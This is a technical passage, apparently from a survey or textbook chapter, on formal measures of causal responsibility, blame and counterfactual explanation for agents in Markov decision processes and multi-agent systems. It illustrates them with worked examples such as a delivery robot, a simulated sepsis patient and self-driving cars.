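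Assigning a degree of responsibility requires knowing the context. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility over all the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how probable it thought they were. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but they don't know which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

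Chockler (2016) notes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the probabilities here describe the agent's beliefs, not chance in the world. Blame therefore depends on whose beliefs we use. A doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing about its fatal side effect has no blame relative to what he or she believed, but may have a lot relative to what he or she should have known. Chockler and Halpern add that one can also use the doctor's beliefs after the death, and that legal theories have used all three.

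For the delivery robot at the original fork, let x again be the probability of a context in which the robot would fall on either route. Choosing the ramp has responsibility 1 for a fall in the contexts where the robot would fall only on the ramp, and 0 in the rest. The choice's degree of blame before the trip is therefore 0.3 − x, which lies between 0.2 and 0.3. If we update the probabilities after the fall, the degree of blame becomes the probability of necessity, which lies between 2/3 and 1. An operator who knew only the MDP's probabilities when choosing the ramp took a modest risk, even if the robot would almost certainly not have fallen on the other route on this run.

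### Splitting an effect between the agents and the environment

An investigator can report both the result of rerunning later actions and the result of fixing them. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose this in *HANSARD*, a design for investigating harm by groups of AI agents. They define an agent's systemic effect as the drop in the probability of harm if we suppress that agent and let the others react. The contingent effect is the drop if we also hold chosen events to what actually happened.

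They are particularly concerned about a harmful task spread across interchangeable agents, each of which would have stepped in for another. Every agent's systemic effect is then close to 0. To detect this, they compare the effect of suppressing all the agents with the sum of the individual effects:

ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v for each agent) / v(all agents).

ρ is (1 − 0)/1 = 1 if either of two agents alone would have caused the harm, and (1 − 2)/1 = −1 if the harm needed both. A high ρ doesn't imply bad intentions, because engineers also build in redundancy to make systems reliable. Sardianos and colleagues have not yet built or tested the design.

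Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the full effect of rerunning into a part that works through later actions and a part that works through the environment. Let Y(a, r) be the expected outcome, given what happened on the run, if the first action is a and the later actions are r. Write a for the real action and a′ for the alternative, r for the real later actions and r′ for the agents' reactions to the alternative. Then the total effect is

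Y(a′, r′) − Y(a, r) = [Y(a, r′) − Y(a, r)] + [Y(a′, r′) − Y(a, r′)].

In the first bracket, the real action is kept, but everyone behaves afterwards as if the alternative action had been taken. The second bracket adds the alternative action's effect through the environment, given those reactions.

Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI recommends a treatment at each step, and a clinician can accept or override it. In one run, the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (which raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. If the patient had still received ventilation at step 10, but the clinician and the AI had then acted as they would have after the override, the probability would have been about 0.374. So 45.6 per cent of the effect works through later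 decisions, and the remaining 54.4 per cent (0.446) through the patient's condition.

If we calculate the environment's part by fixing the later actions at what they really were, the two parts may not add up to the total effect. For example, take the robot with the flat battery, and let Y be 1 if it arrives and 0 if not. Taking the corridor has a total effect of 0, because the robot would speed up and still run out of charge. The reaction part is also 0, because driving fast after the ramp uses even more charge. But with the later action fixed at "slow", the corridor has an effect of 1, so the two parts add up to 1 instead of 0.

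The formula avoids this problem by measuring the environment's part with the reactions already in place, which gives 0 + 0 for the robot. But we could also change the route first and add the reaction afterwards. The split is then 1 − 1, which is more informative because it shows that the corridor would have saved enough charge and that the robot would have wasted it by speeding up. Both orders are equally valid algebraically, so the 45.6 and 54.4 per cent also depend on which one we choose.

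The 2024 paper divides the reaction part among the agents using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. The method adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. In the sepsis case, the AI's reactions get a larger share than the clinician's. The paper suggests that a clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. Without the AI's share, the clinician would bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision at step 10.

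The paper's larger test covered 8,728 alternative actions, each with a total effect of at least 0.8, from 600 failed treatments. The sum of the effect through the clinician and the effect through the AI differed from the true reaction part by up to 95 per cent, whereas Shapley shares always add up to it. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it.

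The method would also give no credit to an agent that works only through others. In a grid world experiment, a language model planner instructed two robots that carried objects to delivery points. When the experimenters made one robot pick up a different object, the planner sent it to a different destination. The planner's share of the effect was zero, and the robot that followed its new instruction was credited with the whole reaction part. The percentages in all these experiments depend on an assumption about the hidden noise, and the paper suggests giving bounds instead where that assumption is doubtful.

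### What an agent could have prevented

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) deals with reactions in another way. It considers agents who act in turn and defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if, given the earlier choices, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever later agents did. The assassin had such a strategy, but the bodyguard did not.

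This standard can leave nobody responsible, which *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) calls a responsibility gap. Suppose three people vote in turn on a proposal that needs two votes, and all vote yes. The first voter could not have guaranteed a no, because the other two might still have voted yes. Neither could the second, because the third might have voted yes. The third could not have either, because the proposal had already passed. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, by contrast, each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

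Chance makes such gaps very common. The robot can't guarantee its arrival on either route, so it is never responsible for a fall. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) therefore measures how much of the outcome's probability the agents could have avoided. Its agents may choose at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For any group of agents, let v be the lowest probability of the outcome that everyone else could bring about if the group keeps its strategies. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley share of the difference between v for all the agents and v for none.

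In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and car 2 fails with probability 0.6. A crash requires both to keep moving. The values of v are:

- both cars keep their strategies: 1;
- only car 1 keeps its strategy, and car 2 brakes: 0.6;
- only car 2 keeps its strategy, and car 1 brakes: 0.2;
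- both brake: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

Car 1's degree is the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second, which is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. Car 2's degree is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. Car 1 is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The two degrees add up to 0.88, and nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which was unavoidable.

These degrees depend on the agents' strategies, not on what happens in a particular run. If both cars brake and crash anyway, both degrees are 0. If neither brakes, the degrees are the same before the crash as after it. The delivery robot that always takes the ramp has a degree of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, whether or not it falls. The measure is therefore useful for comparing policies, but it does not show whether the ramp made the difference on one trip. Mu and Najib also use it as a penalty that agents weigh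 against their rewards when choosing strategies. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, also propose quantitative measures of causal responsibility, using a logic of what agents can bring about in probabilistic systems.

The bodyguard's case shows how much these approaches differ. The table compares an assassin who looks for the antidote first with one who would have poisoned the wine regardless. The actual run is the same in both cases. The antidote goes into the water, the poison goes into the wine, and the victim dies.

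| Approach | Assassin looks first | Assassin always poisons the wine |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Assassin | Both |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 version | Both | Both |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2022 | Assassin | Both |
| Could have guaranteed survival | Assassin | Assassin |
| Mu and Najib | Assassin 1, bodyguard 0 | 1/2 each |

Only the Halpern-Pearl definition and the guarantee standard give the same answer in both columns. To apply the others, an investigator needs to know what the assassin would have done if the antidote had been in the wine. A log of the run doesn't contain that information, so the investigator has to get it from the agent's policy.

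It is unclear which of these approaches comes closest to ordinary judgement. According to Chockler, the original degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which people judged sequences of decisions by several agents, and no formal measure consistently matched their judgements.

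## The smallest change of actions that would have altered the outcome

The definitions so far start from a candidate cause and test it. An engineer can also start from the desired outcome and look for the fewest changes of action that would have produced it. One change is enough for the delivery robot with the flat battery, which would have arrived if it had taken the corridor and still driven slowly.

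Tsirtsis and colleagues developed a method for finding such changes in an MDP. They define a counterfactual explanation as an alternative sequence of actions that differs from the real one in at most k actions and could have led to a better outcome.

### At most k changed actions

Tsirtsis and colleagues search in the counterfactual MDP for the observed run, which they build with Gumbel-max noise. They measure an outcome by its total reward. Because the counterfactual MDP is still partly random, no single sequence of actions is best. The best action at the fifth step, for example, depends on the state the agent has reached after an earlier change. They therefore look for a policy that chooses each action based on the time, the state and the number of changes made so far, and that makes at most k changes on any path.

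Adding a counter to the state enforces the limit. Let aₜ be the action that the agent really took at time t, and let Vₜ(s, c) be the highest expected reward from time t onwards if the agent is in state s and may still change c actions. The agent has two options:

- keep the real action, which is worth R(s, aₜ) + Σ Qₜ(s′ | s, aₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′, c);
- take another action a, which is worth R(s, a) + Σ Qₜ(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′, c − 1).

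Here R is the reward, Qₜ is the counterfactual transition probability, and the sums run over the next states s′. Vₜ(s, c) is the largest of these values. If c is 0, it is the value of keeping the real action. The algorithm starts at the end of the run, where V is 0, and works backwards.

In the example of the robot with the flat battery, arriving is worth 1. If the robot takes the ramp, it has 2 units of charge left for the last stretch, and V there is 0 whatever it does. If it takes the corridor, it has 4 units left, and V there is 1 even if no changes remain, because the robot actually drove slowly. At the fork, V is therefore 0 with no changes allowed and 1 with one change.

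The running time is proportional to n²mTk for n states, m actions, T steps and k allowed changes. With 20 states, ten actions, 20 steps and ten allowed changes, this is about 800,000 basic operations. Checking every action sequence individually would take far longer, since more than 600 trillion sequences differ from the real one in exactly ten places.

The algorithm compares each action with the agent's action at the same step of the real run, which can give odd results. If the taxi waits for one step and then makes all its old moves one step late, most of those moves may count as changes. But turning left at the fifth step does not count as a change if the taxi really turned left then, even if it is now in a different street where the turn makes no sense.

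Tsirtsis and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated process with 20 states, ten actions and 20 steps. The agent followed the best policy 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picked a different action at random. The counterfactual policy always improved the expected reward, though it was unlikely to do worse because it could repeat the real actions. The effect of randomness is more informative. As transitions became less predictable, the average counterfactual reward fell, but the gain over the real run grew. The number of distinct explanations rose quickly with k, so Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest keeping k small if a person has to read the results.

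Tsirtsis and colleagues then used records from a clinical trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, in which 73 patients each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms, on five levels, and the action was the theme of the session, which the therapist chose from 11 options. The possible improvement was small for most patients. With three changes of action allowed, it exceeded 3 per cent for a fifth of the patients. They conclude that most therapists chose almost optimally.

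For one patient, changing three actions would have improved the expected outcome by 9.5 per cent. The changes fell mostly at steps 10, 13 and 16. By step 10, the patient had begun to get worse after improving earlier. The counterfactual policy often replaced cognitive restructuring, which works on negative thoughts, with behavioural activation, which encourages the patient to be more active. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

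The psychologist's comment supports the advice in general, but it is not evidence that this patient would have improved. The model also rests on little data. The 73 patients provided at most 1,460 sessions, spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme, and the method treats the estimates as exact. Therapists may also have chosen themes for reasons that a severity score doesn't capture, in which case the estimated probabilities are not interventional. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the noise model, and they recommend trying other models and testing the explanations on the therapists who made the decisions.

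### When the run stops informing the answer

A counterfactual should depend on what happened in the observed run. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out that the method of Tsirtsis and colleagues can lose this dependence without anyone noticing. As the imagined path moves away from the real one, the observations may stop affecting its probabilities. The result is then an ordinary forecast, which would be the same for any run.

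Under their test, the observed run influences an imagined state and action at time t if at least one next state could follow both that pair and the real pair at that time. If there is no such state, the Gumbel-max model leaves the ordinary transition probabilities unchanged, as it did for traffic jams in a distant part of the taxi's town.

A run of three steps is enough to show the effect. Suppose the delivery robot can leave its dock through the east hall or the west hall. Each hall is crowded on one trip in five, and a crowd delays the robot. Both halls lead to the same lift, which is busy on three trips in ten. On this run the robot went east, met a crowd, and found the lift busy. What would have happened if it had gone west?

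1. Leaving the dock: the robot reaches the west hall with certainty. The real action could lead only to the east hall, so the run has no influence here.
2. Crossing the hall: the possible next states are all at the west end of the building, and the real ones were at the east end. The probability of a crowd is 0.2, as on any other trip.
3. Reaching the lift: both routes can lead to a free lift or a busy one, with the same probabilities. The run has influence again, and the Gumbel-max model implies that the lift would certainly have been busy.

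The claim that the robot would probably have avoided a crowd in the west hall is therefore a general fact about that hall. It also depends on how the modeller names the states. If the modeller recorded only "clear crossing" and "crowded crossing", without the hall, both actions would lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and the Gumbel-max model would imply that the robot would certainly have met a crowd in the west hall too.

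Kazemi and colleagues restrict the search to influenced paths to keep explanations tied to the run. Requiring influence at every step is often too strict. In the example, it would prevent the robot from going west at all. They therefore let the modeller choose a horizon h and require that some path of h steps from each imagined state and action include at least one influenced step. When fewer than h steps remain in the run, they assume the condition holds. The western route fails for h = 1 and h = 2 but passes for h = 3, because both routes lead to the lift.

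The algorithm collects the states that could have followed each real action and searches backwards from them for up to h steps. It then deletes every other state, along with any action that might lead to a deleted one. The result is a smaller counterfactual MDP, to which the method of Tsirtsis and colleagues applies as before. For a simulated epidemic, this reduced the number of states from 19,355 to 43 with h = 3 and to 210 with h = 7.

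The cost is that good alternatives may disappear as well. Kazemi and colleagues tested three models:

- In a grid world, the agent had entered a dangerous square at the third step of an 11-step run. No improvement was possible until h reached 7, at which point the best possible value became available.
- In the sepsis simulator, a patient who had neither died nor left hospital could receive the best policy with h = 3. A run that ended in catastrophe needed a much larger h, because the first few treatments matter most and changing them leads far from the real run.
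- In the epidemic, one person out of ten was infected at the start, and the real policy did nothing for seven steps. Vaccinating that person at the first step would have ended the epidemic, but the planner could do this only once the constraint no longer applied.

In the epidemic, vaccinating the only infected person works on every run, so the explanation is no worse for being general. A modeller might therefore prefer not to impose the constraint. It may be better to report which steps of an explanation are forecasts than to forbid forecasts.

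Influence also depends on the noise model. As with the taxi's traffic jams, a crowd in one hall could make a crowd in the other more or less likely without contradicting the MDP. The run would then be informative at the step where the Gumbel-max model does not use it. But under Beckers' nondeterministic rule, the run stops being informative as soon as the agent departs from its real state or action.

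### A formula for regret

An engineer may want to know whether a particular replacement policy would have done better. Verification researchers usually state requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for properties such as "the robot stays upright for the next ten steps". Such a formula normally describes a system with one fixed policy. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) adds an operator that changes the policy at some point in the past.

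The operator, written I@t.P≥p(φ), is true if, given the observed run, φ would have had a probability of at least p had the change I been made t steps ago. If t is 0, the change is made now. If I is also empty (∅), the operator is true when the ordinary probability of φ is at least p.

One of their examples is a "regret monitor". For a robot with a replacement policy I′, it could be:

∅@5.P<0.9(G[0,10] upright) → I′@5.P≥0.9(G[0,10] upright)

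G[0,10] means "at every step from 0 to 10", counted from the moment of the change. The formula means that if, five steps ago, the robot's own policy had a probability below 0.9 of keeping it upright for the next ten steps, then switching to the other policy at that moment would have raised the probability to at least 0.9.

The first five of the ten steps are in the recorded run, and the last five are in the future. The calculation uses noise inferred from the run for the recorded steps and the ordinary transition probabilities for the future steps. Including the future steps matters when neither policy would have led to a fall during the recorded steps but one would have left the robot on a wet floor. If the comparison stopped at the end of the log, the two policies would look equal.

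The formula is also true whenever the robot's own policy met the standard, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. To find the runs that deserve regret, an engineer should replace the arrow with "and".

Kazemi and Paoletti check formulas by simulating runs until the evidence is strong enough. On four grid tasks, they compared a policy trained for 10 million steps with one trained for only 200, and each check needed at most 125 simulated runs. The test shows that the procedure works when the difference between policies is obvious. The counterfactual probabilities again assume Gumbel-max noise. Kazemi and Paoletti state that they aim to evaluate given changes, not to identify causes. Their logic can confirm that a new policy would have prevented a fall, but it does not identify which of that policy's actions were necessary.

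### Repairs that hold in every model the data allow

Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities and the noise model are known. If either is wrong, a change of actions that appears sufficient to alter the outcome may not be. In October 2026, Lally and colleagues published a search method that allows for both kinds of error, building on their earlier bounds for MDPs with known probabilities.

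Lally and colleagues start with an interval MDP, which gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single number. The analyst has to know which transitions are possible but can estimate their probabilities by counting how often each one occurs. Lally and colleagues calculate the confidence intervals with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard method for proportions. They make the intervals wide enough to contain all the true probabilities at once with a chosen confidence, 90 per cent in their experiments.

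For each step of the observed run, they then calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability of every transition. These limits cover every MDP within the intervals and every noise model that satisfies their assumptions of stability and monotonicity. They calculate the limits with simple formulas, without having to list the models.

Suppose an engineer estimates that the robot falls with probability 0.25 to 0.35 on the ramp and 0.05 to 0.15 in the corridor. The robot took the ramp and fell. If the fall probabilities are p on the ramp and r in the corridor, then by the earlier bounds, the probability that taking the corridor would have prevented the fall is between 1 − r/p and 1 − r. Over the estimated intervals, this probability could be as low as 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4 or as high as 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, compared with a range of 2/3 to 0.9 for the exact probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1.

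The counterfactual limits have the same 90 per cent confidence as the intervals only if the two assumptions about the noise are true. In the cleaner example, the probability that the corridor would have saved the robot is 1. This is outside the range of 0.4 to 0.95, and more data would not make the range include it.

The next step is to search for a repair. Lally and colleagues define a minimal robust counterfactual intervention as a policy that meets two conditions for a required reward λ:

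1. It changes at most k of the real actions on any counterfactual path, and its expected total reward is at least λ in the worst case.
2. No policy that changes fewer than k actions achieves this.

They find it with a version of the recursion that Tsirtsis and colleagues used:

Vₜ(s, c) = maxₐ min_Q [R(s, a) + Σ Q(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′, c′)],

where c′ is c if a is the real action and c − 1 if it is not. When c is 0, only the real action is available. The planner picks the best action, and an imagined opponent then picks the worst transition probabilities that the limits allow. The smallest number of changes whose value at the start reaches λ is the size of the repair.

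If arriving is worth 1 and falling is worth 0, the robot at the fork has a value of 0 with no changes and 0.4 with one change. Taking the corridor is therefore a robust repair if the engineer requires an expected reward of 0.4, but not if the requirement is 0.5. With exact probabilities, this change would give a value of 2/3 and meet both requirements.

The opponent may combine probabilities that no single model would produce together, so the method can require more changes than necessary. It also differs from the Gumbel-max model when next states don't overlap. In the two-hall example, after the robot has met a crowd in the east hall, the probability of a crowd in the west hall could be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case, a crowd is certain, so going west is not a robust way to avoid one. The Gumbel-max model would give the same change a 0.8 probability of success.

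If a run went well, the analyst can instead look for the fewest changes to the agent's actions that would have brought the reward below λ even in the best case. Lally and colleagues describe the actions found this way as responsible for the success.

### One change to avoid the fire, two to reach the goal

In one grid-world run, the agent walked into a fire in the middle of a four-by-four grid. With one change allowed, the robust policy changed the second action to move the agent back towards the start. Most counterfactual paths then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the policy instead changed the action that led into the fire, and over 60 per cent of the paths reached the goal. Lally and colleagues calculated these results with transition probabilities chosen to be unfavourable to the policy.

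The number of actions changed therefore depends on which outcome the analyst asks for. The choice of actions also depends on the outcome, because the step into the fire is not the action changed when only one change is allowed.

To measure the effect of limited data, they learned interval MDPs from 100,000 simulated paths and searched for repairs to 100 suboptimal runs in each environment. The table gives the average worst-case value of the resulting policies, calculated with the true transition probabilities. The planner could change all but one of the actions.

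| Environment | Robust, true probabilities | Robust, learned intervals | Gumbel-max, learned intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, p = 0.9 | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| Grid world, p = 0.4 (more random) | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

In the frozen-lake task, the agent has to fetch a frisbee without falling through a hole in the ice, with a reward of 100 for success and a penalty of 100 for a fall. Learning the probabilities from data barely reduced performance there, whereas assuming Gumbel-max noise changed the worst-case value from positive to slightly negative. As in the earlier experiments with known probabilities, the comparison favours the robust policies because they are optimised for the quantity being measured. The values also vary widely between runs. In the aircraft task, where the agent must avoid another plane,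 the standard deviations were between 326 and 408, far larger than the differences between the averages.

Larger models need more data. The aircraft and sepsis models have many more transitions, so each interval has to be wider to keep the overall confidence at 90 per cent. The worst-case estimates for these two environments were somewhat lower than with the true probabilities, and a policy based on them may change more actions than necessary. Having less data widened the bounds even in the small grid world. With the true probabilities, the bounds on the value of its best policy were 249 and 387. With 10,000 paths, which is more recorded runs than most engineers have for a delivery robot, they were 183 and 398.

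The smallest change found with the learned robust models included only slightly more actions than the one found with the exact model. The Gumbel-max model often gave too few, especially in the aircraft task and the less random grid world. An engineer who relied on it might change one action when the worst case required changing two.

For a simulated sepsis patient whose original run ended in catastrophe, more counterfactual patients recovered and fewer died as the planner changed more treatments. The sepsis task has no Gumbel-max comparison because building that model would have taken too long. The robust model took 141 seconds per run on sepsis. In the aircraft task, the robust model took 10 seconds and the Gumbel-max model took 293.

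### Where a repair and a cause come apart

A smallest sufficient change resembles an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. Both change some of what the agent did, leave the rest as it was, and include no unnecessary changes. Lally and colleagues call their interventions a "robust, policy-based analogue of actual causes". They say "analogue" because an actual cause requires a known context. Their method uses only a range of probabilities, so it requires an improvement in expectation.

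That makes the answer depend on λ. With fall probabilities of exactly 0.3 and 0.1, taking the corridor is a robust repair if the engineer requires an arrival probability of 0.6, but not if the engineer requires 0.7. Whether the ramp caused this particular fall can't depend on which probability the engineer requires.

Halpern's definition tests one set of actions with one set of replacements, but a policy can change different actions on different counterfactual paths. A policy with two changes may alter the third and fifth actions on some paths and the fourth and ninth on others, leaving it unclear which of the real actions count as causes. An analyst could settle this by choosing one set of changes, holding the other actions at their real values, and calculating bounds on the probability that the outcome disappears. Repeating the calculation for each smaller subset of those changes would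 show whether all of them were needed.

Even when every probability is 0 or 1, a repair and a cause can differ, because a repair must make the fewest changes that work, while a cause only has to contain nothing superfluous. Suppose the electric taxi ran out of charge after two detours, and that it would have arrived if it had recharged once or skipped both detours, but not if it had skipped only one. The failure to recharge is a cause, and so are the two detours together, but the search for a repair returns only the recharging. A fleet manager who sees only the repair might install more chargers without learning about the detours.

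An action can be a cause of an outcome even when no change of actions would have prevented that outcome. The weak controller's action counts as a cause of the robot's recovery only if the analyst holds the backup idle. A search that changes only the agent's actions can't do this if the backup belongs to the environment. It may then find no change that would have prevented the recovery, because the backup would probably have saved the robot anyway.

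The difference matters less if the purpose is to prevent the next failure, since an engineer can change the robot's actions but can't disable the backup by imagining it disabled. A repair for one run may still be a poor guide to later runs. As Tsirtsis and colleagues note, a sequence of actions can look suboptimal in retrospect even if the agent followed the best possible policy. In the example with the two halls, the Gumbel-max model implies that going west would have avoided the crowd with probability 0.8, so a single change appears to bring a large improvement. But the two halls are equally good choices, and a robot reprogrammed to go west every time would still meet a crowd on one trip in five.

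## From a cause to an explanation someone can use

An operator who sent the delivery robot up the ramp learns little from hearing that taking the ramp caused its fall. The operator already knew the route and wants to know why the robot fell on this trip when seven in ten trips end safely. Whether a cause explains an outcome therefore depends on what the listener knows, as well as on the model and context used to judge whether one event caused another.

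Halpern and Pearl define explanation in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. His job is the explanation for someone who knows that asbestos is dangerous but not where he worked, while the link between asbestos and cancer is the explanation for someone who knows about his job but not the danger.

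### What the listener did not know

The definition represents the listener's knowledge as a set K of contexts that the listener considers possible. In the basic version, the listener knows the causal model and is unsure only of the context. X = x is then an explanation of the outcome φ, relative to K, if:

1. EX1: φ happens in every context in K, so the listener takes the outcome as established.
2. EX2: X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in every context in K where X = x is true. A sufficient cause meets all the conditions for an actual cause except minimality.
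3. EX3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X satisfies EX2.
4. EX4: X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so the listener considers it possible but doesn't already know it.

A cause can fail to be an explanation. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and it takes both matches to start a fire. Each match is a cause of the fire. But if the listener thinks lightning may have struck, some contexts in K contain one arsonist, one match and a fire that lightning started. Then telling the listener about the first arsonist alone doesn't explain the fire, but telling them about both does. If the listener already knows that only these two people could have started the fire, they also know that both dropped matches, so under EX4 there is nothing left to explain.

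Some events therefore have causes but no explanation. Halpern and Pearl accept this, since people do speak of inexplicable events. When someone discovers a fact and says it explains everything, Halpern and Pearl take K to be what the person knew just before the discovery. Their definition requires only that an explanation be possible, not that it be true, though they note that a truth requirement is easy to add.

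"It took the ramp" fails EX4 for an operator who knows that the robot always takes the ramp. An operator who didn't know that ramps are riskier could still learn something from it, and Halpern and Pearl's general version covers this case by letting an explanation include part of the causal model. *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic* (Finzi and Lukasiewicz, 2012) extends the definitions of cause and explanation to a probabilistic logic that represents actions explicitly.

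### Explanations that hold in most contexts

EX2 is strict, because a single exception rules an explanation out. Victoria has a tan, and a friend suggests that she got it on holiday in the Canary Islands. It may have been cloudy there, and she may have gone to a tanning salon, so the holiday is not a full explanation. Halpern and Pearl call it a partial explanation and measure its goodness:

goodness = P(X = x is a sufficient cause of φ | X = x),

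where the probabilities already take into account that φ happened. If it was sunny with probability 0.9, given the tan and the trip, the holiday has a goodness of 0.9.

To apply this to the robot, suppose that it picks each route half the time and the operator hears only that it fell. Falls depend on the parcel, which is secure with probability 0.7, slightly loose with probability 0.2 and very loose with probability 0.1. A slightly loose parcel topples the robot only on the ramp, and a very loose one topples it on either route. If the robot took the ramp and fell, there are two possibilities:

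- The parcel was slightly loose. This has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the ramp was a cause of the fall.
- The parcel was very loose. This has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the ramp was not a cause, because the robot would also have fallen in the corridor.

"It took the ramp" therefore has a goodness of 0.10/0.15 = 2/3. This equals the probability of necessity for the loose-parcel model, and both would change with the noise model.

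If the model has a variable for the parcel, the operator can also consider explanations that mention it. The table compares three candidates by their probability given the fall, their goodness, and their explanatory power. Explanatory power, a measure from Gärdenfors, is how probable a fall would have been given the explanation, before anyone knew of the fall. A fall had a probability of 0.2 overall.

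| Explanation | Probability | Goodness | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took the ramp | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| The parcel was slightly loose | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The parcel was very loose | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The ramp is the most likely of the three to be true, but it would also be the least satisfactory explanation. Halpern and Pearl note that this tension between probability and goodness is general. An explanation can also have high goodness but low power. If a listener thinks there is a tiny chance that some other gas fed a forest fire, the presence of oxygen is a very good partial explanation of the fire, but it hardly makes a fire more likely.

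These figures use the 2015 version of actual cause. Halpern and Pearl wrote their definition of explanation for the 2005 version, though they say it also works with other versions. Under the 2005 version, the analyst could suppose that a very loose parcel was only slightly loose. The ramp would then count as a cause in every context where the robot took it, and its goodness would rise to 1.

Adding a variable can also create an explanation without any new knowledge of the cause. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that sometimes has no picture even though its picture tube works. The blank screen may have no full explanation if the unknown reason is part of the noise, but it gets one if the modeller adds a variable that stands for "the unknown reason". They compare this to introducing gods to explain natural events, or naming a cluster of symptoms. An engineer could likewise add "stability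 fault" to the robot's log for every fall that nobody understands, which would give each of those falls an explanation without helping anyone.

Which explanation is useful depends on what the listener can do. Beckers (2022) distinguishes sufficient explanations from counterfactual ones. Roughly, a sufficient explanation gives facts that guarantee the outcome, and a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have avoided it. For example, a very loose parcel guarantees a fall on either route, which is useful to whoever loads the robot. If the parcel is slightly loose, whoever plans the route can use the fact that taking the corridor would have avoided the fall.

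### A graded score for larger models

These calculations are easy for one fork and three kinds of parcel. In a large model, a program may have to search exponentially many contingencies to find causes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with sampling. Its measure is called probabilistic causal impact.

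They introduce it with a bank that rejects every woman and checks only men's credit scores. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because a man with her score would have failed the check, and a woman with a better score would still have been rejected without a check. The Halpern-Pearl approach identifies her gender as the cause by holding fixed that she did not fail a credit check. SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among a model's inputs, tends to split responsibility about equally between gender and credit.

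Probabilistic causal impact combines two counterfactual questions about each candidate cause. Would the outcome have persisted if the candidate had kept its value, and would it have changed if the candidate had been different? The analyst supplies three things:

- a distribution over which variables to treat as candidate causes and which to hold at their actual values;
- a distribution over the alternative values of a candidate;
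- a function that scores the change in the outcome.

The program draws samples from these distributions, simulates the results and averages the scores. Each contingency contributes to the average in proportion to its weight, whereas under Halpern's definition one suitable contingency is enough to make an event a cause. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

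In the robot example, the analyst's weights determine how much of a cause the weak controller is. The weak controller steadied the robot, and the backup, which would have succeeded with probability 0.9, stayed idle. We look here only at the second question, whether the recovery would have failed without the weak controller. It would certainly have failed if we hold the backup idle, but only with probability 0.1 if we let the backup react. Holding the backup idle in half of the samples gives an average failure probability of 0.55, and holding it idle in a tenth of them gives 0.19. The weak controller counts as a cause with both weightings.

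Urbaniak and colleagues regard the weights as an advantage, because they can reflect how ordinary a contingency is. Someone who drops a match beside a fuel pump seems more responsible for the fire than someone who drops it far away and happens to singe a squirrel, which then runs to the pump. The drawback is that a rare but decisive contingency may contribute almost nothing to the average, or the sampling may miss it.

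In tests on a synthetic model, the scores agreed with the actual-causality verdicts in all ten checks, including cases of preemption and irrelevance. The method also worked on problems that an exact search could not finish within 60 minutes. It had to hold variables fixed, because without that step it ranked Alice's credit above her gender, as SHAP can. Urbaniak and colleagues also applied the method to a deployed property-valuation model trained on millions of data points.

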